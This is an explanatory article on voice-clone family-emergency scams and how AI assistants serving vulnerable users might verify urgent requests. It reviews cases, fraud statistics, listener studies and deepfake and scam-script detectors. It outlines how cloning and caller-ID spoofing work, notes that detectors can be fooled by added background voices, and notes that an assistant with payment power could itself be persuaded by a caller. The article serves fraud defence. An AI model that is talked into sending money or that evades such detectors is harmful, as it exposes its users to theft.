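# How AI assistants acting for vulnerable users should verify urgent requests from familiar voices

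## Forged family emergencies and the assistants that answer the phone

A family emergency scam is a fraud in which someone posing as a relative in trouble asks the victim to send money quickly and often to keep it secret. Its older name, the grandparent scam, comes from its usual targets. For years callers relied on a bad line, sobbing and the victim's guess about which grandchild was calling. Since at least 2023, criminals have also used cloned voices. A cloned voice is synthetic speech that software generates from a recording of a particular person to imitate them.

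Over the same period, AI assistants, programs built on language models that act on someone's behalf, have begun to answer calls, read messages and make payments. An assistant working for an older person may therefore receive the fraudulent call before its user does, or may send the money itself. In either case, it has to work out whether the caller is who she sounds like, which families have always judged by ear.

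### The Brightwell case

On 9 July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered her phone and heard a young woman sobbing. The date comes from the *Sharon Brightwell* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. "I know my daughter's cry," Brightwell later told WFLA, a Tampa television station. Its report, *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025), remains the fullest account of what followed.

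The young woman said she had been texting at the wheel and had hit a pregnant woman, and that the police had taken her phone. A man then came on the line, said he was her attorney, and told Brightwell that her daughter was in custody and needed $15,000 in cash for bail. He told her not to let the bank know what the money was for, since that could affect her daughter's credit. Brightwell withdrew the cash and packed it in a box as he had instructed, and a driver came to the house to collect it. A caller then told her that the unborn child had died and that the family would agree not to sue if she paid another $30,000.

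Brightwell did not pay the second sum. Her grandson had been with her the whole time, and The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* quotes his mother, April Monroe, as saying he was "in just as much panic and worry". In Monroe's account, the lie was exposed when she texted him from work on her lunch break. In WFLA's account, a family friend called Brightwell with the real daughter on the line. In both, Brightwell learned the truth through a channel the callers did not control. Her grandson's presence had not protected her, because he believed the story too.

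The script left few chances to detect or stop the fraud. The story about the confiscated phone gave Brightwell a reason not to ring her daughter's number, and the attorney's involvement kept the conversation with the forged voice short. The warning about credit kept the bank teller from asking questions. The money was cash in a box, so there was no transfer to cancel.

Reports differ on which number the call came from. WFLA reported that it looked like her daughter's, but in FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller blamed the confiscation for having to use a different number. An assistant that treats known and unknown numbers differently would have responded differently in each version. Nobody has publicly established that software produced the voice, either. The family believes the callers cloned it from videos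 on social media, but FOX 13 News noted that detectives had not confirmed this.

A later case shows the same methods with more time pressure. In May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and claimed that a Mexican cartel had kidnapped her daughter, as Arshad (2026) recounts in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. He played a few seconds of what sounded like the daughter in a panic, cut it off, and asked whether anyone was with her. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. Her daughter had been at work all day. Scammers keep victims on the line to stop them from talking to a calmer friend or relative who might see through the lies, according to *False alarm, real scam* (2025) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

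### How the forgery works

The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes how a typical cloning system chains three neural networks. A speaker encoder takes a recording of the target, often from a video on social media, and reduces it to a compact description of the voice's tone, accent and habits of speech, leaving out the words spoken. A speech synthesiser then combines that description with the text the operator wants spoken and works out how the voice would say it, usually as a map of which frequencies sound at each moment. A vocoder turns the map into an audio waveform that a phone can play.

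The encoder has already learned from many speakers how voices differ, so it needs very little audio of a new one. Arshad cites tests by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of speech yielded a clone with an 85 percent match to the original. That figure measures resemblance, not the share of listeners the clone would deceive. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice-security company Pindrop, says in *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, published by AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, that cloning a voice eight years ago took 20 hours of recordings. Both companies sell protection against this kind of fraud, but others can easily try the tools. When the testing organisation Consumer Reports assessed six cloning products in March 2025, four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) let its researchers clone a voice from publicly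 available audio after only ticking a box to affirm that they had a legal right to the voice.

Caller ID spoofing, which makes a call appear to come from a different number, requires no AI. The displayed number is data sent with the call, and some internet telephone services let the customer set it. If the number matches one in the recipient's contacts, the phone shows that contact's name and may show a photograph, so the call appears to come from someone the victim knows. US carriers now attach digital signatures to many calls to make spoofing harder. However, signatures can be lost when a call passes through older equipment, and even a valid one verifies at most the right to use a number, not who is speaking.

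A live video forgery also imitates a person's face. The software uses pictures of that person and a camera feed of the impostor. In each frame, it locates the impostor's eyes, mouth and head, draws the imitated person's face with the same pose and expression, and lays it over the impostor's. The call application receives the result as if it came from an ordinary camera. Developers trained many of the underlying models with a method the Senate Aging Committee describes, in which one network generates faces and another tries to pick out the fakes until it no longer can. Newer tools use other techniques.

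The best-known loss on a video call was at the engineering firm Arup. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a meeting in which, Arshad writes, every colleague he recognised was a fake. He had suspected a phishing attempt beforehand, but dismissed the suspicion when he saw familiar faces. The evidence for families is much thinner. In WAND's *Mom warns of AI FaceTime scam after voice clone poses as daughter*, Erika Anderson of Jacksonville, Florida, describes a FaceTime call in which the caller looked and sounded like her child, but this is only one person's account.

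### How often it happens

These crimes are hard to count. The fullest official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which tallies complaints people file with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| All complaints from people aged 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion |
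| Complaints mentioning AI, all ages | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Complaints mentioning AI, aged 60 and over | 3,143 | $352 million |
| Investment fraud mentioning AI | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud mentioning AI | 626 | $19 million |
| "Distress" scams imitating a loved one | no count given | over $5 million |

People over 60 filed 37 percent more complaints than in 2024 and reported 59 percent more in losses. No such comparison is possible for AI-related complaints, because the FBI did not record them as a category in 2023 or 2024. The category includes any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone has checked that AI played a part. The FBI lists the $5 million in distress scams in its chapter on AI but does not state that every case involved a cloned voice.

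Taken at face value, the figures show that forged family emergencies are a tiny part of fraud against older people, and that most of the money stolen with AI's help goes to fake investments. AARP's figures are similar: of the impostor scams reported to its helpline in 2025, about 20,400 involved a fake business or government agency and only 700 a fake relative. Researchers at Microsoft analysed 531,000 fraud reports from the helpline and the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, and found that scams victims described as AI-enabled rose twentyfold from 2023 to 2025. That rise needs some discounting, because victims had heard far more about AI by 2025 and were more willing to blame it.

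Most fraud never appears in official counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, that found about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a newer survey of 5,173 US adults, found that 13 percent of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Most victims told a bank or a payment app instead, and most of those who told nobody thought reporting would not get their money back. Gallup estimates that losses in 2025 totaled $68 billion, more than four times the amount reported to the FTC.

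The FTC's estimate of total fraud losses, including unreported ones, is very uncertain. People over 60 reported $3 billion in fraud losses to the agency for 2025, and it thinks the true figure is between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, according to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*. (Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the lower bound as $13.3 billion.) Even the upper figure, which is about 40 times the reported amount, would not make family emergencies a leading source of loss. Multiplying the FBI's $5 million for these scams by 40 gives some $200 million, while people over 60 reported losing $3.5 billion to investment fraud, before any adjustment for underreporting.

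That sum assumes that victims of distress scams are as likely as others to appear in the data, and they may well be less likely. Brightwell's family, for example, went to the county sheriff, while the FBI counts only reports filed with its own complaint centre. Victims also have to suspect AI to mention it. They usually have no recording, only the memory of a short, frightening call, and in listening experiments people often mistake a clone for the real speaker. Victims can also be certain they heard a clone when the caller was an accomplice sobbing convincingly over a poor line. In Gallup's survey, 12 percent of scams reportedly included AI or a deepfake, but Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect.

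Investment frauds mentioning AI cost $632 million, while all investment frauds cost over $8 billion. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would be the same if most of those frauds had used no AI. Nobody knows how many families a cloned voice has deceived. This uncertainty matters for an assistant because a rule that applies only to synthetic speech would not stop a human impostor with the same story.

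### What an assistant can do

In late 2026, an assistant can become involved in a call like Brightwell's at several points. Google's Pixel phones and Apple's iPhones can answer a call from an unknown number, ask who is calling and why, and show the reply as text before the user decides whether to speak. A call that appears to come from a saved contact normally skips this screening, which scammers exploit by spoofing the contact's number. Some phones can also listen during a call and sound an alert if the conversation resembles a fraud. Assistants with access to a person's messages can read texts that arrive before or after the call, and agents that work through connected accounts can send email, buy things and make payments.

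The effect of an assistant's mistake depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only warn the user, she can ignore the warning, and a frightened parent may do so. If it can refuse a call or stop a payment, its mistakes affect her whether she agrees with them or not. An assistant that can make payments creates another danger, because a caller who persuades the assistant no longer needs to persuade her.

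In the Dover case, Brightwell withdrew cash from her bank and handed it to a driver, so the power to block payments would not have helped. An assistant could still have intervened earlier, by noticing during the call that a stranger wanted bail in cash and told her not to tell the bank, or by messaging her daughter. Many other frauds use payment channels that software can reach. Gallup found that victims personally sent the money in about half of all scams, and of those, 42 percent used a payment app and 31 percent a credit or debit card.

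### Whom it protects, and how it can fail

A vulnerable user here means a person at higher risk of fraud, or of harm from it, because of age, illness, isolation or circumstance. Age alone is a poor guide to the general risk, since Gallup found similar rates of victimisation across age groups. But in FTC data for 2023, people over 60 were 53 percent more likely than younger adults to report losing money to someone posing as a friend or relative. Older victims can also lose a great deal. Inland News Today reports that 6 percent of them lost $100,000 or more in 2025, and that those victims accounted for 70 percent of the age group's total losses. Income matters too. Among scammed households earning under $80,000 a year, 58 percent told Gallup that the loss had caused moderate or severe hardship.

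Vulnerability in this sense differs from a lack of capacity, which means being unable to make a particular decision for oneself. Brightwell could make her own decisions, but she had false information and very little time. An assistant that treated every user over 70 as incapable would take away choices that most of them are entitled to make, including sending a grandchild money without explaining why.

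The assistant can fail the mother by treating a fraudulent request as genuine (a missed scam) or a genuine request as fraudulent (a false alarm). Some daughters really do crash their cars and call from a police station on a borrowed phone, in tears, asking for money that day. To the mother, such a call can sound very much like the one Brightwell took, so an assistant suspicious enough to stop every forgery would also turn away some real daughters.

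There are four views on how an assistant should handle an urgent request. Some people want it to check the call for signs that the speech is synthetic or that the conversation follows the pattern of a fraud. Others would have it disregard how the caller sounds and confirm the request through a separate channel that the caller did not choose and does not control, such as a call to the daughter's own number, a code word the family agreed on in advance, or an automatic exchange between the two phones. A third group would delay the transfer, whatever the voice sounded like, long enough for the user or a trusted contact she named beforehand to check or cancel it. A fourth group thinks the assistant should tell the user plainly what looks wrong and then do as she decides, because it is her money and her daughter.

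## How much a familiar voice still proves

The mother has usually heard the voice and formed a belief about who is calling before any of these checks begin. How much she should trust that belief depends on how often a cloned voice sounds right to listeners and how often the person's real voice does. Researchers have measured both, mostly with strangers' voices and calm speech, and a few have studied whether knowing the speaker helps.

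### Who is speaking, and whether anyone is

Recognising a speaker and noticing that speech is synthetic are separate tasks. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested each task on a separate group of about 300 people. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using only two of each speaker's recordings. Listeners heard clips that averaged about five seconds.

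The first group heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. When both clips came from one real speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip came from a real speaker and the other from that speaker's clone, the median was 83 percent. It was 11 percent for two different people paired for their similar voices, so the listeners were not just answering "same" to everything. The clones were still somewhat less convincing than the real speakers, since 59 percent of listeners answered "same" to every pair from one real speaker, but only 27 percent did so for every pair with a clone.

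The second group heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67 percent of the real voices and 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57 percent for scripted speech and 77 percent for unscripted, although the study could not separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length.

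Other estimates are close to this. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 papers that estimated average accuracy for audio at 62 percent. That figure has a wide margin of error because only eight of the meta-analysis's estimates concerned audio.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners did even worse. They cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of audio each, then asked 50 people in Britain to label clones and real recordings as human or AI-generated. The listeners called 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices human, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a second experiment the figures were 70 and 72 percent. These listeners probably did worse than Barrington's partly because Lavan's team had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from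 every recording. Barrington's listeners could still hear these, and the six clips that all of them classified correctly were real recordings full of "um"s and mouth noises.

The same experiments show that people easily come to doubt a real voice. When Lavan's team mixed the real recordings with generic AI voices, which are easier to spot, listeners judged 81 percent of the real recordings to be human, compared with the 62 percent above when the team mixed them with clones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) describe a larger study, an online guessing game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Compared with a similar game in 2021, accuracy on fakes had barely changed (73 percent then, 71 now), but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 73 to 64 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech. Lavan's results suggest that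 the newer game may instead have contained better fakes, which made players second-guess the real clips. Under either explanation, a mother who has been reading about voice clones may doubt a real call from her daughter.

Only one of these experiments, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), used scam scripts. The researchers wrote the openings of four calls, about a bank account, a tax debt, a lottery and a prize. Two men and two synthetic voices each read some of the scripts, once calmly and once urgently, making 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The 22 listeners classified 37.5 percent correctly, but this can't fairly be compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, because they could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. A separate measure of how well they told human from synthetic voices was about zero, and is the safer result to quote. The synthetic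 voices were stock ones that didn't imitate anyone in particular.

The listeners' reasons are more useful than their score. They took pauses, stumbles and filler words as signs that a voice was human, but the researchers had written those into the scripts for both the human and the artificial voices. They also thought expressive voices were human and flat ones artificial, although some of the flat voices belonged to people. An artificial voice that sobbed and stammered would therefore seem human on both counts.

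Practice doesn't help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 young adults listened to about 12 minutes of speech labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards their brain activity differed more clearly between the two kinds of voice, but their answers hardly improved. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved somewhat more, from 67 percent correct in their first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen.

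### Whether it helps to know the speaker

A mother who has heard her daughter speak for decades may notice flaws in a cloned voice that a stranger would miss. The best evidence for this comes from *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025), which used recordings and clones of pairs of people who knew each other. 47 of these people rated the recordings and clones of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance, and 47 strangers did the same. The strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings. The friends rated the clones lower, or at best about equal, on every trait but dominance, and they gave higher ratings to clones they thought were closer to the original. So people who know a speaker do react to flaws that strangers miss or even prefer. But the participants were never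 asked to say which voices were fake, and finding a friend's voice slightly less trustworthy than usual doesn't mean they would hang up on a cloned caller.

Tests in which listeners judged whether a voice was real have mostly used famous voices. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, describes preliminary results in an article for CREST, a British centre that researches security threats. Her 120 listeners identified AI-generated samples about 73 percent of the time when the supposed speaker was Linus Sebastian, who has a limited fan base, and 63 percent when it was Donald Trump. McVean suggests that a well-known voice reminds listeners of everything they know and feel about the person, which distracts them from the sound. One listener, for example, thought the speaker was an "idiot" and concluded that it must really be Trump.

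Other results conflict. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that 28 Spanish listeners were about equally accurate whether they knew a celebrity's voice (77 percent) or not (74 percent). It also cites a 2021 survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50 percent for unfamiliar voices and 80 percent for familiar ones. By contrast, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners who knew a university professor identified a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37 percent of the time.

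There are good reasons not to assume that what holds for a president's voice also holds for a daughter's. People know Trump's voice from speeches and interviews, where he speaks in much the same way each time, and strong opinions about him can determine their answer before they listen closely. A mother knows how her daughter sounds when she is tired, joking or lying. The brain may also handle personally familiar voices differently. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, report that it represents them more distinctly. A forger also has hours of clean audio of a president but perhaps only a few seconds of a private person, which may produce a worse clone.

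McVean's explanation, though, could apply more strongly to a mother than to a voter. Feelings about the speaker may distract listeners from the sound of the voice, and few feelings are stronger than fear for one's child. None of these experiments asked parents to pick out clones of their own children's voices. McVean plans to test family and friends next, but until someone does, we can only guess how large a mother's advantage is.

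*Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* reports that people comparing two clips are more likely to say "same speaker" when the voices are young or female, but Barrington's listeners said "same" less often for women's voices than for men's. The tasks differed, and together the results do not support treating a daughter's voice as easier or harder to fake than a son's.

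### Older listeners

Age seems to make synthetic speech harder to recognise. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025) compared 58 younger adults (average age 31) with 60 older adults (average age 61). Both groups heard sentences spoken by people or by Google's speech synthesiser and judged which were which. The older group mistook synthetic speech for human speech more often, but the groups did not differ in how they judged real voices.

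High-frequency hearing loss does not seem to explain why older listeners did worse. Hearing loss usually begins with high frequencies, where synthetic speech carries less detail, so Herrmann and Cui removed everything above 4 kHz for some listeners in both groups. The younger listeners kept their advantage. A further experiment with 161 people pointed to prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. People who were better at naming the emotion in a spoken phrase were also better at spotting synthetic speech, even after the researchers allowed for age and hearing.

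Two larger studies found no such trend, but neither was well suited to detect one. Müller and Choong's age comparison stops at 49, and Barrington's listeners were as old as 77 but averaged 35. Age may also matter less with clones than with Google's stock voices, because even young listeners can hear few flaws in a good clone. However, Herrmann and Cui excluded people with hearing aids or a history of neurological disease, so many of the users an assistant is meant to protect may do worse than their older group.

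### A staged call from a trusted number

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (Sharevski et al., 2025) tested cloned voices in phone calls, which are closer to a real call from a relative than short clips on a website are. The study involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent a voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice, from a number they trusted, with a request of the kind a scammer would make. Based on the participants' accounts, the researchers describe the combination of voice and number as highly persuasive. Participants on both sides of the call thought it would work especially well in a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could think of was a code word.

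These seven calls are useful evidence that the attack works on ordinary people who know each other, and of what it feels like to be targeted. They are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if every recipient had complied, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 59 to 100 percent. The calls also don't show how much the voice mattered apart from the caller ID. Someone who sees her brother's name on the screen may believe a fairly bad imitation. Testing this would require a comparison group who got the same call from an unknown number.

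### What the voice is worth as evidence

The figures from Barrington's first group allow a rough calculation of how much a voice that sounds right should reassure the listener. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the voice sounds right if the caller is genuine, divided by the chance that it sounds right if the caller is an impostor. A ratio of 1 means the voice is no evidence either way. Multiplying the odds that the caller is genuine, estimated without considering the voice, by this ratio gives the updated odds.

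For a clone, the ratio is 100 percent divided by 83.3 percent, or 1.2. Suppose that, from the story alone, a mother would put the chance of fraud at 50 percent, which means the odds that the caller is genuine are 1 to 1. Recognising the voice raises those odds to 1.2 to 1, which lowers the chance of fraud only to 45 percent.

Before voice cloning, an impostor had to rely on sounding similar. Barrington's pairs of similar-sounding strangers approximate that situation and give a ratio of 100 to 11.1, or about 9.

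| Chance of fraud before counting the voice | After, if an impostor would be a similar-sounding stranger | After, if an impostor would use a clone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 90% | 50% | 88% |

Recognising a voice used to be strong evidence of who was calling, but it is close to worthless against a clone. The likelihood ratio for a given call lies between those two cases, since some impostors still use their own voices. If half of them used clones and half were similar-sounding strangers, the ratio would be about 2.1, and recognising the voice would lower a suspicion of 50 percent to 32 percent.

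These are medians from strangers listening to strangers, so the second decimal place is not meaningful, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact inputs. The 25th-percentile listeners in each condition scored 85.7 percent and 69.2 percent, again a ratio of about 1.2. A mother might instead judge whether the voice sounds like a living person. Barrington's second group called 67.4 percent of real voices real and 39.2 percent of clones real, a ratio of 1.7. In Lavan's first test of clones, the figures were 62 and 58 percent, a ratio of less than 1.1. Reducing a suspicion of 50 percent to 5 percent would require a ratio of 19.

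A voice that sounds wrong is stronger evidence than one that sounds right. At that same lower quartile, listeners answered "different" for about 14 percent of genuine pairs and 31 percent of pairs with a clone, so that answer roughly doubles the odds of fraud. An assistant therefore has some reason to take it seriously when its user says her daughter sounded odd, but very little reason to relax when she says she would know that voice anywhere.

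### Panic, bad lines and crying

The ratio could be higher or lower in an emergency call, and laboratory studies offer only hints. Panic is the hardest condition for them to reproduce. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tried to prime the emotions of 47 listeners before they marked the parts of a recording they thought were synthetic. The priming had no overall effect on accuracy, but the listeners were already doing worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they judged cloned newsreaders, and it did not generally hurt their performance. Neither manipulation comes close to the stress of believing that one's daughter is in jail. Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse outside the laboratory, where they are not listening for a fake.

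The limited frequency range of a phone line may not make synthetic speech much harder to recognize. An ordinary call has traditionally carried little above 4 kHz, and Herrmann and Cui cut their recordings at about that frequency without reducing listeners' ability to tell synthetic speech from human. Dropouts and traffic noise are more of a concern, and the mother can easily blame them for anything that sounds off.

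Crying probably does the most to weaken a familiar voice as proof. The clips that produced the ratio of 1.2 were of people reading sentences or answering questions in an ordinary voice. A real daughter in tears sounds less like herself, so fewer genuine calls would pass as hers. A mother who expects her to sound strange will also excuse differences in the voice of a clone or an accomplice. Both changes push the ratio towards 1. Sharon Brightwell's claim, "I know my daughter's cry", may have been true on any other day, but nobody has measured how well parents can tell one adult's sobbing from another's over the phone.

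The mother has an advantage over listeners judging recordings, because she can question the caller. Barrington and colleagues suggest drawing a suspicious caller into a longer conversation with open-ended questions, partly because their listeners did better on long, unscripted speech. To answer convincingly, whoever operates the clone must also know what the daughter would say.

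## The case for detecting forged voices and scam scripts

A frightened mother cannot easily question a caller, but software can examine the call for her. The strongest argument for relying on it is that the family does not have to agree on a code word, name a trusted contact or remember a rule under stress. It can run on every call, including the first fraudulent one a household receives. It can also interrupt the fraud while the victim is still on the phone, which matters most when the money is cash, as in Brightwell's case.

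Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a call to Majik B., an IT professional in California, that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address. His phone then displayed a scam warning, so he hung up and checked his bank's app, which showed no fraudulent charge. This is one customer's story, chosen by the company that makes the product, but the warning reached him while he still found the caller convincing.

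Forged-voice detection examines the sound of a call and scam-script detection examines what is said, so they fail on different calls.

### From sound to score

A forged-voice detector usually begins by removing silence and cutting the remaining speech into short frames. It then describes each frame in numbers. Some detectors use acoustic features that engineers designed, such as the energy in each of 64 frequency bands. Others use representations that a large neural network has learned from a great deal of speech. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested both kinds at Microsoft. Their feature-based detector had 3.6 million parameters, and those using learned representations had about 317 million.

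A classifier trained on labelled examples of real and synthetic speech takes this description and produces two numbers, one for each possibility. Microsoft's detectors combine them into a score:

$$s = 0.5\,(l_{\text{synthetic}} - l_{\text{genuine}})$$

A detector gives speech a higher score when it is more likely to be synthetic, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more clones but also flags more real people. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses synthetic speech as often as it flags real speech. Random guessing has an equal error rate of 50 percent.

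The classifier learns on its own which flaws indicate a fake, and it sometimes learns the wrong ones. King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that a detector could score well by measuring silence, because the real recordings in two standard training datasets had longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes. Researchers have fooled such detectors by adding noise or by replacing perfect digital silence with the faint sound of an empty room. King sees a fundamental problem in cloning methods that a detector has never encountered, because people will keep inventing new ones.

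### Unfamiliar clones and telephone lines

On clean recordings, the best commercial detectors now make almost no mistakes. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* ranks detectors on 4,524 short clips of English speech, half of them real and half from about 25 speech generators. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), written by Neural Defend employees, reports that two of the company's detectors made three errors each in the October 2026 results. In May the leading system had an error rate of 1.95 percent, nearly 30 times as high as theirs.

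The leaders' scores are a poor guide to how the other products perform. At their default thresholds, Hive's detector missed 30.5 percent of the synthetic clips, and Reality Defender's flagged as synthetic 53.7 percent of the real clips it accepted for analysis. Nine of the 11 publicly downloadable systems scored between 48 and 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. The real clips may also be unusually easy, since they come from well-known collections of read speech, one of which is the basis of a standard training set for detectors.

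Other tests show that detectors often fail on unfamiliar clones. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight ready-made research detectors on ten cloning systems, most of them from 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29 percent, and most of the others did little better than guessing. Seed-VC was the hardest system to detect, with no detector getting below 41 percent. It converts one person's speech into another person's voice, so an accomplice could sob and the cloned voice would sob too. *XMAD-Bench* (2026) found that, across several languages, detectors that were nearly perfect on familiar data sometimes did no better than chance on other datasets. Commercial developers can retrain their detectors as new cloning tools appear, which probably explains much of their lead over research detectors, but a criminal can still use a tool the developers have not yet seen.

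Forged voices are harder to detect over a phone line. Many detectors depend on traces above 8 kHz, and *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) points out that phone compression discards those frequencies. *SENTRY* (2026), which presents a detector for live calls, reports an equal error rate of 1.25 percent on wideband audio and 5.05 percent through a simulated telephone channel. It attributes much of the difference to the channel, although the two tests also used different speakers and cloning systems.

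Internet calls also make synthetic speech harder to detect. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other services, which suppress noise, compress the sound and lose some of the data. A detector trained on the original recordings had an equal error rate of 5.4 percent on untransmitted audio and 13.8 percent on average after transmission. Training on transmitted speech cut the second figure to 8.4 percent, and a method that taught the detector to look for features that survive transmission cut it to 6.8 percent. Developers can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy if they train detectors on the kind of audio that phones deliver.

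Delgado and colleagues ran the most realistic telephone test. Eighty people in several countries role-played genuine and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using ten speech generators they chose themselves. The researchers kept these calls out of training. Set to flag 1 percent of genuine speech, their leading detector caught 88.2 percent of synthetic clips that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3 percent of those they played through a loudspeaker. Both figures are averages over verdicts made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech.

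This is much stronger evidence than a mother recognising her daughter's voice, which had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the caller is either the daughter or a clone, the absence of an alarm from Microsoft's detector has a ratio of about 4 for loudspeaker playback (99 to 23.7) and about 8 for direct injection (99 to 11.8). It would lower a 50 percent suspicion of a clone to 19 or 11 percent, respectively. An alarm would be even stronger evidence, because the detector is at least 76 times as likely to flag a clone as a real voice.

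A call like Brightwell's could be harder for a detector than those to the bank. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detection research has used neutral, read speech, although newer generators can also laugh, sigh and whisper. Background noise is another difficulty. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Univaso and San Segundo (2025) added the babble of other voices to a cloned phrase that Hive's detector had rated certain to be synthetic. The detector then put the probability that the phrase was synthetic at 5 percent with moderate babble and zero with louder babble. They tested only one phrase, but a caller who claims to be at a police station has an obvious excuse for voices in the background.

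### Reading the conversation

Scam-script detection avoids these acoustic problems because it analyzes what the caller asks for. Usually, speech recognition transcribes the call. Each time someone finishes speaking, a language model reads the conversation so far and judges whether it is a fraud. If the model judges that it is, the phone displays or sounds an alert.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested this design with five language models on transcripts of Chinese phone calls. Some transcripts came from real calls on public video sites. Others were synthetic and included harmless conversations built around suspicious words. The models had to answer "FRAUD" or "SAFE" after every turn. They caught between 98% and 100% of the frauds (recall). At least 94% of their alarms were correct on the real calls, but as few as 70% were correct on the synthetic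 ones (precision).

A precision of 0.70, together with the models' recall and overall accuracy, implies that the two worst performers flagged about four in ten of the harmless synthetic calls. In one of the study's examples, the detector labeled a call as fraud after an airline agent helping a customer rebook a flight mentioned payment for the change. Ordinary calls contain fewer suspicious words than the synthetic ones, but a far larger share of them are genuine, so there are more chances for a false alarm.

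Shen and colleagues then allowed the models to answer "UNCERTAIN" and wait for more of the conversation. Precision rose from 0.70 to 0.83 in one model and to 0.85 in another, which roughly halved the share of harmless synthetic calls they flagged. The flight call ended with the correct verdict. But recall fell to between 0.90 and 0.98, and some correct alarms came later. In a call from a fake police officer, the original system raised the alarm at the sixth utterance, after the caller mentioned personal information and credit card fraud. With the extra option, it did so at the tenth, when he asked for identity card details, and a victim who complies quickly may already have answered by then.

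The Korean system *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses a language model fine-tuned on the typical course of a scam. It scored 0.98 on scam detection, 13 percent higher than the older general model GPT-4o. However, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) built a collection of real scams for *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* and found that general language models handle unfamiliar scams better than fine-tuned ones. A family's assistant must cope with new scams because criminals can rewrite a script in an afternoon.

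A detector can also score the sound of a conversation directly, without a transcript. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* that gives a first score after 10 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds. On 320 English test calls, it ranked a random fraudulent call above a random legitimate one 99.5 percent of the time. Synthetic voices spoke both sides of every call, so the detector could not have succeeded merely by spotting synthetic speech. However, the 99.5 percent figure is for complete calls. The training rewarded a correct verdict at the end of the conversation, and Vo and colleagues say early prediction still needs work.

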